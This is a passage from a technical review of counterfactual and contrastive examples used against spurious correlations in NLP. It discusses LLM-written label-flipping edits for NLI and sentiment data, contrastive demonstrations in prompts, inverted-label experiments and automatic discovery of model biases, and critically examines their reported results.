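Human annotators who labelled 510 examples from the evaluation chose the intended label for 83.1% of the DISCO edits and 82.6% of the human edits. Contradictions were the hardest for GPT-3 to write. Annotators chose the intended label for 92.4% of its edits from contradiction to entailment but 76.2% of its edits from neutral to contradiction, where it tended to produce another neutral example. Li and colleagues saw the same mistake in the Llama-2 chat models. Human editors write contradictions more reliably, but Chen and colleagues point out that they often do it by adding a negation, which strengthens the correlation between negation and the contradiction label that the pairs are supposed to break.

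Adding the DISCO data to 100,000 examples from SNLI raised RoBERTa-large's average accuracy on seven robustness tests from 71.0% to 77.5%. It got both halves right in 55.2% of pairs, up from 47.1%. However, if the DeBERTa filter itself relies on a shortcut, it will approve edits that satisfy the shortcut and reject good edits that don't.

A more recent pipeline, from December 2025, aims its edits at particular spurious features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* looks for pairs of adjacent words in SNLI hypotheses that go with one label. It scores a word pair *w* and a label *l* by

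log count(*w*, *l*) × log [*P*(*l* | *w*) / *P*(*l*)].

The second factor is large when the word pair makes the label much more likely than usual. The logarithm in the first factor stops very common pairs from dominating. With the raw count, "in the" ranks first for contradiction, although only 42% of its 33,127 appearances are in contradictions. With the logarithm, "nobody is" ranks first, and all 1,784 of its appearances are in contradictions.

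GPT-5-mini then edits only the premise. For example, "tall human" always appears with the neutral label in SNLI, because captions rarely give a person's height. Adding "tall" to a premise about a standing man changes the label of the hypothesis "A tall human standing" from neutral to entailed. The same method suits words like "nobody". Like "not", they have to stay in place while the text around them changes the answer.

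GPT-5-mini wrote the edits, and both it and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to approve each one. Jaimes does not report how many they rejected, so the error rate is unknown. Both models also had to assume that anything the premise doesn't mention is absent from the scene. Without this assumption, some of the contradictions might be neutral.

In the resulting test set, 50% of hypotheses containing "nobody is" were contradictions, down from 100%. Jaimes fine-tuned the ELECTRA-Small classifier on 14,631 pairs mixed with ordinary SNLI examples. It then got both halves right in 81.0% of the test pairs, up from 63.5%, while its accuracy on ordinary SNLI items fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. However, the same pipeline wrote the training and test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-5-mini writes. The pipeline also creates a new spurious correlation. It edits premises only towards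 entailment or contradiction, so a model that recognises an edited premise can rule out "neutral".

### Finding the words to edit

A method that writes pairs automatically needs a way to distinguish words that express the reviewer's opinion, such as "funny", from words that don't, such as "Spielberg", when both appear mostly in positive reviews.

*C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) first ranks the words in a text by how much a small change in each word's representation affects a trained classifier's error. To test the top word, it has BERT suggest four substitutes and runs the classifier on the four new sentences. If the classifier labels two positive and two negative, the word counts as causal. Otherwise, *C2L* tests the next word. In "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", the ranking alone picks "celebrity", but the substitution test picks "not".

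The method then builds its pairs by masking, which replaces a word with a blank. Masking the causal word leaves the text without a clear label, while masking another word keeps the label the same. Masking the causal word is a weaker change than an edit that flips the label, because it removes the evidence for one label without adding evidence for the other.

Choi and colleagues trained BERT on 1,700 original film reviews and tested it on Kaushik and colleagues' edited ones. Accuracy rose from 89.3% to 92.6%. Masking the top-ranked word without the substitution test gave 91.9%, so most of the gain did not depend on the test. The remaining 0.7 points is smaller than the variation between runs. Using four substitutes instead of one protects the test against random mistakes by the classifier, but not against a consistent bias. If the classifier has learned to associate "horror" with negative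 reviews, replacing "horror" with "romantic" can change its answer, and "horror" may pass as a causal word.

Other methods estimate a word's causal effect by comparing similar sentences with and without it. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, found that this effect shrinks when a sentence contains several causal words. In "This movie is excellent and marvelous", removing "excellent" has little effect because "marvelous" still makes the sentence positive. They measured the average effect of positive and negative words in Kindle book reviews. For each word, they counted the other words in the sentence with the same sentiment, subtracted those with the opposite sentiment, and grouped the results by this difference.

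| Surplus of words with the same sentiment | Effect of a positive word | Effect of a negative word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.547 | −0.493 |
| 1 | 0.459 | −0.498 |
| 2 | 0.289 | −0.325 |
| 3 | 0.239 | −0.207 |

A method that keeps only words with a large effect could therefore discard real opinion words as spurious. Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to rank words by their probabilities of necessity and sufficiency instead. Let *p₁* be the probability of a positive label with the word and *p₀* the probability without it. If a positive word never makes a sentence more negative, their formulas simplify to

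necessity = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / *p₁*

sufficiency = (*p₁* − *p₀*) / (1 − *p₀*).

The numerator in both is the ordinary effect. Some invented probabilities that give effects close to the measured ones can show how the denominators affect the results.

| Rest of the sentence | *p₀* | *p₁* | Effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other praise | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
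| Three other words of praise | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

Sufficiency stays high because it divides the effect by the largest improvement that was possible. Necessity does not solve the problem because it shrinks along with the effect. Cheng and colleagues still ranked words by a weighted sum of the two, and got the best results with equal weights. They tried only weight ratios between 0.5 and 1.5, so it is unclear whether sufficiency alone would have done as well.

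They treated the top-ranked words as causal and trained classifiers to rely on them more than on other words. Across three small models and six combinations of training and test data from different domains, accuracy was always higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, by between 0.1 and 4.9 points and about 2 points on average.

The shrinking effect also matters for pairs written by hand. If a review praises a film in four places, changing one of them probably won't change the label, so an edit meant to flip the label has to change enough of them to reverse the overall opinion. Negation needs separate care. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "not" and "hardly" break the assumption behind their formulas, because "excellent" makes a review more positive in most sentences but not in "not excellent".

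## Putting the pairs in a prompt

A training set can contain thousands of pairs, but a prompt usually has room for only about a dozen demonstrations. A calculation with invented numbers shows why a few pairs could be enough.

Suppose a model weighs two rules for labelling film reviews, one based on opinion and one based on genre, and starts with odds of 1 to 4 against the opinion rule. Suppose also that each demonstration's label fits the true rule with probability 0.9. Each demonstration then changes the odds as follows:

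new odds = old odds × *p*(label | opinion rule) / *p*(label | genre rule).

A hostile review of a horror film, labelled "negative", fits both rules, so the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the odds stay the same. An edited version that praises the film, labelled "positive", fits only the opinion rule, so the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9.

| Demonstrations | Odds for the opinion rule | Probability of the opinion rule |
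|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Any number of ambiguous reviews | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One label-flipping pair | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Two label-flipping pairs | 81 to 4 | 95% |

All of the evidence here comes from the praised horror film, so a single counterexample would shift the odds just as much, whether a person chose it or a program found it. A pair has the advantage of also counting against features the editor left alone, as it does in a training set. A rule based on the director's name, for example, gives both reviews the same label and so gets exactly one right. The probability of the two labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under that rule and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the opinion rule, again a ratio of 9.

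The pair provides no evidence against a rule based on the edited words. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because a rule that lists all the edited words fits every pair. Varied edits lengthen the list and perhaps make the rule less plausible a priori, but they never contradict it.

Real models don't follow this calculation. The eight counterexamples in Si and colleagues' punctuation test should have multiplied the odds against the sentiment rule by 9⁸, or about 43 million, but text-davinci-002 kept following sentiment.

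### Film reviews as comparable demonstrations

*Comparable Demonstrations Are Important in In-Context Learning* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2023) seems to report the most direct test of pairs in a prompt. The test ran on gpt-3.5-turbo, with label-flipping pairs from the data of Kaushik and colleagues. Hand-written edits are expensive for a training set, but Fan and colleagues point out that a prompt needs only a few. Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per review, so the edits for six pairs would cost $3.90.

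Fan and colleagues first tested whether pairs help the model work out the task. They told the model that a friend had read an instruction and written an output for each of several inputs. They showed it four labelled IMDb reviews and asked what the instruction had been. They collected 100 answers for each of three ways to choose the reviews: at random, by similarity in meaning, or as two random pairs. They graded the answers by hand but do not report whether the graders knew which prompt had produced each answer.

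The pairs gave clearly better descriptions than the other two methods, and similar reviews did surprisingly badly. The bad descriptions were either too narrow, such as an instruction to judge reviews of comedies, or too vague, such as a request for an "overall evaluation" of a text. The comedy instruction is still to judge whether reviews are positive or negative, so it identifies the causal feature and is wrong only about which texts to judge. A model can make that mistake without using genre to decide the label.

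The rule a model writes down may also depend little on the examples. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, asked GPT-4o for rules that separate two classes in five tasks, including recognising pneumonia in medical images and identifying truthful hotel reviews. The prompt described the task and included either 30 random demonstrations or none. The best of five rules classified 68.6% of test items correctly in both cases. The prompt about the friend did not describe the task, so gpt-3.5-turbo needed its examples, but sentiment is easy to guess from film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative".

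Fan and colleagues then measured accuracy with 4, 8 and 12 demonstrations, taken from IMDb for sentiment and from SNLI for inference. They tested on the same two datasets, on Yelp and Amazon reviews, and on the two test parts of MNLI, one with texts from the genres in MNLI's training data ("matched") and one with texts from other genres ("mismatched"). The table gives the percentage correct with 12 demonstrations.

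| Choice of demonstrations | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.6 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 74.4 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| Most similar to the test item | 96.3 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 75.8 | 71.9 | 74.9 |
| Most similar within each label | 96.3 | 91.0 | 84.4 | 75.8 | 72.6 | 73.5 |
| Random pairs | 95.4 | 94.4 | 90.8 | 77.2 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Most similar pairs | 96.4 | 93.8 | 90.2 | 77.3 | 72.7 | 74.8 |

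Random pairs raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 85.4% to 90.8% but did not help on IMDb, the dataset the demonstrations came from. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that the model picks up things specific to film reviews from ordinary IMDb reviews, while pairs direct it to the sentiment itself.

The gain on Amazon grew from 3.2 points with four demonstrations to 5.4 with twelve, mostly because accuracy with random demonstrations fell from 86.8% to 85.4%. Accuracy with random pairs rose less, from 90.0% to 90.8%.

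### Pairing, balance or better examples?

Each accuracy comes from only 500 test items. If two prompts are equally good and each gets about 73% of inference items right, chance alone will often produce a difference of several points. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.73 × 0.27 / 500) ≈ 5.5 points.

The largest gain from pairs on inference was 4.0 points, so every inference gain is within this margin. The formula assumes a separate sample of items for each prompt. If all the prompts were tested on the same 500 items, and exactly one of two prompts was correct on only a tenth of them, the margin would shrink to about 2.8 points and a few of the gains would exceed it. Pairs also did better than random demonstrations in all 12 comparisons on MNLI, though sometimes by as little as 0.1 points. A small real gain on inference is plausible, but these data aren't enough to establish it.

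The Amazon result is stronger, since 5.4 points exceeds a margin of about 4.0. The 3.4-point gain on Yelp barely exceeds its margin of 3.2.

Even if the gain is real, it may come from balanced labels rather than from the pairing. A label-flipping pair always contains one positive and one negative review, so the labels are balanced, whereas four random draws from a balanced pool split evenly only 37.5% of the time. The table contains a partial check, because choosing the most similar reviews within each label presumably also balances the labels. Compared with choosing the most similar reviews regardless of label, this raised accuracy by 7.2 points on Yelp and 2.8 on Amazon, so balance clearly matters, at least for similar demonstrations. On Amazon, though, random pairs still did 6.4 points better than the balanced choice, so balance is unlikely to explain the whole gain. On MNLI's matched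 part, the balanced choice did as well as random pairs.

The editing is harder to rule out as an explanation, because half of the texts in the pairs are edited reviews, which may be clearer examples of praise and criticism. A prompt with six original reviews and edits of six *other* reviews, with balanced labels, would keep the editing and remove only the pairing. Fan and colleagues did not include this comparison.

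They also did not measure reliance on any particular feature. Higher accuracy on Amazon fits the idea that the model relied less on some feature peculiar to film reviews, but nobody knows which one. To find out, someone would have to change one feature of the test reviews at a time and compare the flip rates with and without pairs in the prompt.

### Showing GPT-4 the twin of its question

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, put a much closer example in the prompt, an edited version of the test item itself with a different correct label. They wanted to know whether this would mislead the model into copying the example's label, since language models tend to repeat text. They tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the edited SNLI items of Kaushik and colleagues and on four grammar tasks with two labels each. For each task they used the 1,000 test items that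 shared the most words with their edited versions.

The table gives the percentage correct with 16 random demonstrations, and after the twin was added at the end.

| Task | GPT-3.5, 16 demonstrations | GPT-3.5, with twin | GPT-4, 16 demonstrations | GPT-4, with twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, edited premise | 83 | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Inference, edited hypothesis | 84 | 88 | 92 | 92 |
| Property of the main verb | 51 | 61 | 76 | 86 |
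| Presence of an adjective | 81 | 92 | 97 | 100 |
| Irregular past-tense verb | 56 | 86 | 89 | 94 |
| "Hopes to" versus "proved to" | 52 | 84 | 54 | 87 |

The twin never lowered accuracy and often raised it substantially on the grammar tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that both models understood how the twin differed from the question. Some of the gains have a simpler explanation. The twin always has a different label, so in a task with two labels, a model can always be right by giving the opposite of the last example's label. Gains were small on the inference tasks, where this trick only narrows three labels to two, but GPT-4 also had little room to improve there because it already scored above 90%.

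GPT-3.5 did not use the trick consistently. With the twin as its only demonstration, it scored just 53% on the task that separates "hopes to" from "proved to" and 57% on the main-verb task. No one could use this method in practice anyway, because whoever read and edited each question to make its correctly labelled twin could answer the question at the same time.

Wang and colleagues also built prompts that contained a spurious feature. They used six sentence constructions from HANS, each of which can occur with or without entailment. "The professors knew that the students ran" entails that the students ran, but "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" does not entail that the tourists shouted. In one version of the prompt, all eight demonstrations with a given construction were entailments, and eight SNLI examples without it were non-entailments. In the other version, the construction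 always appeared with non-entailment. The test set contained 1,000 entailments and 1,000 non-entailments, all with the construction, so the construction did not predict the answer.

These are the results for the "knew" and "believed" sentences. The gap is the difference in accuracy between entailments and non-entailments.

| Model | Construction in the demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
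|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no demonstrations | 59 | 81 |
| GPT-3.5 | always entailment | 56 | 86 |
| GPT-3.5 | always non-entailment | 78 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | no demonstrations | 58 | 84 |
| GPT-4 | always entailment | 67 | 66 |
| GPT-4 | always non-entailment | 51 | 98 |

GPT-4 answered "non-entailment" almost every time when the demonstrations paired the construction only with that label. The same demonstrations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 19 points, even though they were misleading. Wang and colleagues report the size of each gap but not its direction. The pattern would make sense if, without demonstrations, GPT-3.5 was biased towards entailment and GPT-4 towards non-entailment. A misleading prompt could then improve accuracy by cancelling an existing bias, without helping the model tell "knew" from "believed".

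That explanation can't fully account for every construction. On sentences such as "The managers next to the professors performed", GPT-4's gap fell from 8 points to zero whichever label was paired with the construction. GPT-4 already classified 96% of these sentences correctly with no demonstrations, so it probably needed the examples only to identify the task. The spurious feature seems to do the most harm when the model identifies the causal one less reliably.

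A contrastive pair for the difficult construction is easy to write. For example, "The professors knew that the students ran" and "The professors believed that the students ran" have different labels. Wang and colleagues tested twins and spurious features separately, so their results do not show whether such a pair would undo the bias.

### When the labels contradict what the model already knows

Everything a contrastive pair adds to a prompt depends on which label goes with which text. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that accuracy fell only slightly when random labels replaced the correct ones in the demonstrations. A model that relies so little on correct labels would learn almost nothing from a contrastive pair.

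Inverted labels are a harder test of this than random ones. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters up to eight demonstrations in which praise was always labelled "NEG" and criticism "POS". The table shows the percentage of short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset that each model labelled correctly according to the usual meanings of "POS" and "NEG", so a model that had fully learned the inverted rule would score 0%.

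| Model | 8 correct labels | 1 inverted label | 4 inverted labels | 8 inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0 | 92.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 90.7 | 76.1 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 91.8 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
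| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

None of the models came close to 0%. The base version of Llama 3.1 followed the inverted labels most often, on 62.6% of the reviews. On a news dataset with four topics, where the demonstrations replaced each topic with the next one in a cycle, the instruct version gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the shifted one 20.8%. The remaining 35% of its answers matched neither, so the demonstrations disrupted its answers more than they taught it the shift.

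Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size cannot override the meaning of a label from a prompt, citing an "override rate" of zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the inverted one, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracies support only the claim that eight demonstrations were not enough. Accuracy was still falling between four and eight demonstrations in every model, so more demonstrations might have lowered it further. The prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment as positive or negative, which contradicted the inverted labels.

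Larger models can follow inverted labels. *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested gpt-3.5-turbo on 288 reviews from the same dataset. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 73% with four inverted demonstrations and to 17% with eight.

Most contrastive pairs require much less than this, because their labels are correct and agree with the ordinary meaning of the words. The two conflict when a task defines a label unusually. Suppose a moderator wants "toxic" to cover threats but not insults, and writes a pair in which a threat is labelled "toxic" and an insult "not toxic". A small model may keep labelling insults as toxic, because the word usually covers them. Calling the label "threat" would avoid the problem.

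The demonstrations' subject matter can also influence the answer, even when the labels are correct and balanced. In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, four sets of news articles with the same labels in the same order. In one set, every article leaned towards business, whatever its label. With that set, the model gave "business" an average probability of 34% on the test articles, compared with 25% to 28% with the other sets. A quarter of the test articles were about business.

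The two halves of a pair share a subject, so six pairs of film reviews cover six films, while 12 separate reviews would cover 12. It is therefore worth choosing pairs from varied texts.

Jang and colleagues correct for the influence of the subject by calculation. They have the model label each demonstration using only the others, average the resulting probabilities, and divide its prediction for the test item by that average:

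corrected score = *p*(label | test item, demonstrations) / average *p*(label | one demonstration's text, the other demonstrations).

Half the weight in the average comes from versions of the texts with their words shuffled, which isolates the influence of individual words. Across 27 datasets, the correction raised GPT-J's average F1 score from 0.48 to 0.60.

*Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding* (2025) describes another correction. It gives the match between text and label more influence by comparing the model's output probabilities under correctly and incorrectly matched demonstrations. The average gain over seven tasks was at most 1.8 points. Both corrections need access to the model's probabilities.

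### Looking for the influence of single words

A *saliency map* could in principle help show whether a model compares the two halves of a pair, which accuracy cannot show. It scores each word in the prompt by its influence on the answer. If the model used the pair as intended, the edited words and the labels should score high.

Liu, Xu and colleagues compared saliency maps for different versions of a prompt that had four film reviews as demonstrations. One version had inverted labels, and another had neutral words in place of the sentiment words. Their "contrastive demonstrations" are alternative versions of the same prompt, so no single prompt contained both halves of a contrast.

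Inverting the labels lowered their average saliency for all 20 test reviews in GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters (*p* < 0.001). In text-davinci-002 it rose for 16 of the 20, but this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.23). According to the paper's abstract, the effect of inverted labels is more noticeable in larger models, which fits the accuracy results better than the saliency scores. The sentiment words were also more salient than their neutral replacements for all 20 reviews in GPT-2, but there was no clear difference in text-davinci-002. Replacing the sentiment words had little effect on accuracy, probably because the models could already recognise sentiment.

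These results are weak evidence about how models use demonstrations. All 20 test reviews followed the same four hand-picked demonstrations, and GPT-2 was bad at the task. For text-davinci-002, Liu, Xu and colleagues estimated saliency from only five altered copies of each prompt, which left many words with a score of zero. A more useful test would put both halves of a pair in one prompt and check whether the edited words become more salient than when each half appears without the other.

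### Finding near-pairs among photographs

Changing only the belly pattern in a photograph of a bird is harder than editing a sentence. In *Retrieving Counterfactuals Improves Visual In-Context Learning*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) instead search a labelled collection for photographs close to the edited version they want. Their method, CIRCLES, builds a new set of demonstrations for each question given to a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

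1. The model lists the attributes of the image that decide the answer, such as a grey breast.
2. For each attribute, it suggests another plausible value and writes a caption for the image as it would look with only that attribute changed.
3. A separate model, CLIP, scores every image in the collection by how well it matches the caption. The score also rewards images whose question resembles the one being asked.
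4. The prompt combines 16 of the best matches with the 16 images most similar to the original.

In one example, a photograph shows a Magnolia Warbler. The most similar images mostly show Myrtle Warblers, and a model given only those images named the wrong species. CIRCLES added images of similar-looking birds that differed in features such as the black head markings, labeled with their species, and the model answered correctly.

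The main comparison is between CIRCLES and a prompt of the 32 most similar images. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with that prompt and then with CIRCLES. The tasks are identifying bird species (CUB), identifying flower species (Flowers), and answering two sets of general questions about images, one of which (VizWiz) comes from real users.

| Model | CUB | Flowers | OK-VQA | VizWiz |
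|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.4 → 72.0 | 86.7 → 93.3 | 26.7 → 31.3 | 56.1 → 57.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 → 77.0 | 96.4 → 97.8 | 36.9 → 37.8 | 74.0 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 72.3 → 74.9 | 93.1 → 94.7 | 42.6 → 43.2 | 70.8 → 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.2 → 82.2 | 98.8 → 99.0 | 43.7 → 43.5 | 73.8 → 77.6 |

The smallest gains are mostly for the larger model of each family, with Qwen2.5-VL 7B on VizWiz as the main exception. Demonstrations of any kind can also lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL 3B answered 75.8% of the VizWiz questions correctly without demonstrations, more than it did with CIRCLES.

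The method helped more when there were fewer images to choose from. After Xiong and colleagues removed three quarters of the bird collection at random, the relative gain grew from 10% to 16% for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.9% to 4.3% for Gemma 3 12B. They also found that varying several attributes worked better with only four retrieved near-pairs, while concentrating on fewer attributes worked better with 16.

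The pairs in CIRCLES are only approximately contrastive, because a photograph of another bird also differs in pose, light and background. Xiong and colleagues say that they do not aim to identify causes formally. The main comparison includes no prompt with 16 similar and 16 random images, so greater variety may account for part of the gain. The model also chooses which attributes to vary. If it wrongly selects the background as a deciding attribute, the search will collect birds in front of different backgrounds. Birds of the same species would then form label-preserving pairs, which could still be useful, but the experiments measured accuracy, not reliance on backgrounds.

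### Models that reason before they answer

CIRCLES comes closest to testing paired demonstrations on models from 2025. There seems to be no published test of contrastive text pairs on the leading models of 2025 or 2026, or on any model that reasons at length before it answers. *Training-Free Test-Time Contrastive Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that retrieves examples of successful and failed reasoning and puts both in the prompt. Two such examples can differ in many ways, so they cannot show the model which feature of the input matters.

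Reasoning does not necessarily replace pairs, because a model can write out why a review is hostile, and so find the causal feature, without basing its final answer on that reasoning. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) addresses cases where the model reasons step by step and then answers from a shortcut in the question. The method calculates the probability of each next word with and without the reasoning in the prompt, and favours words that the reasoning makes more likely. This improved accuracy on five benchmarks. It also made the answers depend more on the content of the reasoning, which Yamaguchi checked by replacing the model's own reasoning with correct or random reasoning.

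A review's genre may influence a reasoning model's answer even when the model's reasoning discusses the critic's opinion and never mentions horror. A test of pairs on such a model should therefore compare its final answers to reviews that differ only in genre.

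## Finding counterexamples automatically and naming the bias

Someone has to suspect that genre is a spurious feature before they can write a pair that isolates it. Ravuru and Srivastava found candidate features by asking a language model to find patterns in the data. In *Causal-Guided Active Learning for Debiasing Large Language Models*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2024) look for groups of the model's mistakes that seem to share a cause. They then either tell the model in words which feature to ignore or show it counterexamples.

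### From similar representations to a described bias

The method assumes that the correct answer depends on what a text means. If a model has captured the meaning of two inputs and represents them almost identically, their correct answers should match. If the answers differ, the model has presumably represented something else that the inputs share. Du and colleagues call this a *counter example pair*. Two inputs *Xᵢ* and *Xⱼ*, with correct answers *Yᵢ* and *Yⱼ*, form such a pair if

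*S*(*Hᵢ*, *Hⱼ*) > *τ* and Sim(*Yᵢ*, *Yⱼ*) < *α*.

Here *Hᵢ* is the hidden state of *Xᵢ*, which is the list of numbers that the model's top layer produces at the end of the input. *S* is the cosine similarity of two hidden states, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and *τ* is the threshold above which they count as alike. Sim is 1 if the two correct answers are identical and 0 otherwise, so any *α* between 0 and 1 requires the answers to differ.

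A panned horror film and a praised one would qualify if the model represents both mainly as horror. Three filters then remove less useful pairs:

- *Predictive:* the model answers at least one of the two inputs correctly. Otherwise it may have understood neither.
- *Influential:* the model gets the other input wrong and gives its correct answer a low probability.
- *Typical:* the model gives both inputs the same answer.

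To group the remaining pairs, Du and colleagues compare the two hidden states number by number, average the numbers that nearly agree and set the rest to zero. They compress the result to two dimensions and run a clustering algorithm, which leaves out isolated points. They then give GPT-4 up to 500 pairs from each cluster, five at a time, to identify which feature the model seems to be using, and use it to condense the answers into at most three descriptions.

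Llama-2 answered "entailment" for both examples in one MNLI pair. In the first, the premise gives a sewing speed of thirteen to sixteen inches a second or more and the hypothesis says that more than 13 is possible, so the answer is right. In the second, the premise is "that was robert frost" and the hypothesis is "robert frost was a poet", so the answer is wrong and should be "neutral". The description given for such pairs was word overlap.

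These two items differ in almost everything and share at most one spurious feature, unlike the halves of a contrastive pair. Only the Frost item is a counterexample, and the prompt includes only items like it.

The method recovered known biases based on a response's position, length and format from human votes on chatbot responses, and suggested a new bias towards a "confident tone". It also found seven of the nine kinds of stereotype in BBQ, a set of questions about social groups.

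The Frost item shows how uncertain these descriptions are. Llama-2 may have answered "entailment" because Frost really was a poet, not because of word overlap. The main evidence for a description is that accuracy rises when the prompt mentions it, which is weaker evidence than the editing test that Ravuru and Srivastava used. GPT-4 may also have named some biases because its training data discussed them.

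The definition is a weak filter. A model chooses its next word from the top-layer hidden state at the end of the input, so two inputs that lead to the same answer will tend to have similar hidden states, whatever led to that answer. A sarcastic rave that the model misreads as hostile could pair with a truly hostile review without any shared spurious feature. The clustering must separate such cases using few mistakes. Du and colleagues set the thresholds to leave 10,000 to 30,000 pairs but only 30 to 70 wrongly answered inputs, so each mistake appears in hundreds of pairs. The influential filter also tends to select mislabelled data, since a model can confidently reject a label because the label is wrong.

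### Telling the model and showing it

Du and colleagues name a bias by adding a sentence stating that the feature "is not related to" the goal of the task. They use only two descriptions, because longer lists could lower accuracy even when each description helped alone. They show the bias by replacing ordinary demonstrations with the same number of counterexamples, keeping the correct answers in the same order.

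The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In Chatbot and MT-Bench, the model picks the better of two responses and is correct if it agrees with most human judges. UNQOVER, like BBQ, tests for stereotypes. "Known bias" is a prompting method based on biases that researchers had already identified.

| Model and prompt | Chatbot | MT-Bench | MNLI | HANS | BBQ | UNQOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
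| Llama-2-13B, no demonstrations | 38.9 | 34.5 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 23.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, known bias | 42.7 | 41.2 | 67.2 | 55.0 | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, bias named automatically | 40.5 | 43.3 | 67.4 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.3 |
| Llama-2-13B, ordinary demonstrations | 40.4 | 46.9 | 66.1 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 23.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, counterexamples | 41.6 | 49.8 | 64.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 | 32.3 |
| Vicuna-13B, no demonstrations | 35.2 | 43.8 | 66.7 | 38.3 | 47.9 | 33.3 |
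| Vicuna-13B, known bias | 38.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 35.2 |
| Vicuna-13B, bias named automatically | 39.9 | 50.0 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| Vicuna-13B, ordinary demonstrations | 37.3 | 46.9 | 71.0 | 62.5 | 59.7 | 48.9 |
| Vicuna-13B, counterexamples | 39.8 | 49.4 | 69.5 | 63.7 | 65.5 | 58.5 |

Automatic descriptions did about as well as the biases researchers already knew, which is the best result for the method.

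Compared with ordinary demonstrations, counterexamples from MNLI raised Llama-2's accuracy on HANS from 53.1% to 59.3% but lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 66.1% to 64.1%. Vicuna's scores moved in the same directions. If the models relied less on word overlap, we would expect this trade-off, because overlap usually points to the right answer in MNLI but is useless in HANS. Mislabelled or unusual demonstrations could also explain the loss on MNLI.

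Most of Llama-2's gain on HANS, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, came from items whose hypothesis only reuses words from the premise. Accuracy on these items rose from 63.6% to 74.0%. It rose from 47.0% to 54.8% where the hypothesis repeats an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 48.6% to 49.2% where it repeats a whole clause.

The prompt with counterexamples ends with an instruction not to "utilize biased information", which the prompt with ordinary demonstrations lacks, so some of the 6.2-point gain on HANS may come from that instruction. Separating its effect from that of the counterexamples would take two more prompts, one with ordinary demonstrations plus the instruction and one with counterexamples alone.

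On UNQOVER, naming the bias with the usual "is not related to" sentence raised Llama-2's accuracy from 23.4% to only 26.3%, while counterexamples raised it to 32.3%. Accuracy reached 60.3% when Du and colleagues named the bias using a template from earlier work, which also tells the model to treat people equally and to choose "unknown" when it lacks information. UNQOVER asks questions that the text does not settle, so this instruction almost tells the model the answer. About 34 of the 37 points gained therefore come from the change of template.

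The same template raised Vicuna's score only from 33.3% to 35.3%. Counterexamples raised it to 58.5%, almost 10 points higher than with ordinary demonstrations. Neither approach is consistently better, even across two models of the same size.

### Using one model's biases to correct another

The method needs a model's hidden states and the probability it gives to the correct answer. Companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide the hidden states, so Du and colleagues put the descriptions they had obtained from Llama-2 into prompts for GPT-4.

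| GPT-4 prompt | Chatbot | MT-Bench | MNLI | HANS | BBQ | UNQOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 57.4 | 65.3 | 80.1 | 65.1 | 90.7 | 88.9 |
| Bias named, from Llama-2 | 58.9 | 66.2 | 82.4 | 67.8 | 87.0 | 98.7 |

GPT-4 improved on five of the six datasets, although the gains on Chatbot and MT-Bench are small enough to be due to chance. It got worse on BBQ. Unlike UNQOVER, BBQ includes many questions that the text answers, and a model told to prefer "unknown" may give that answer to those questions too.

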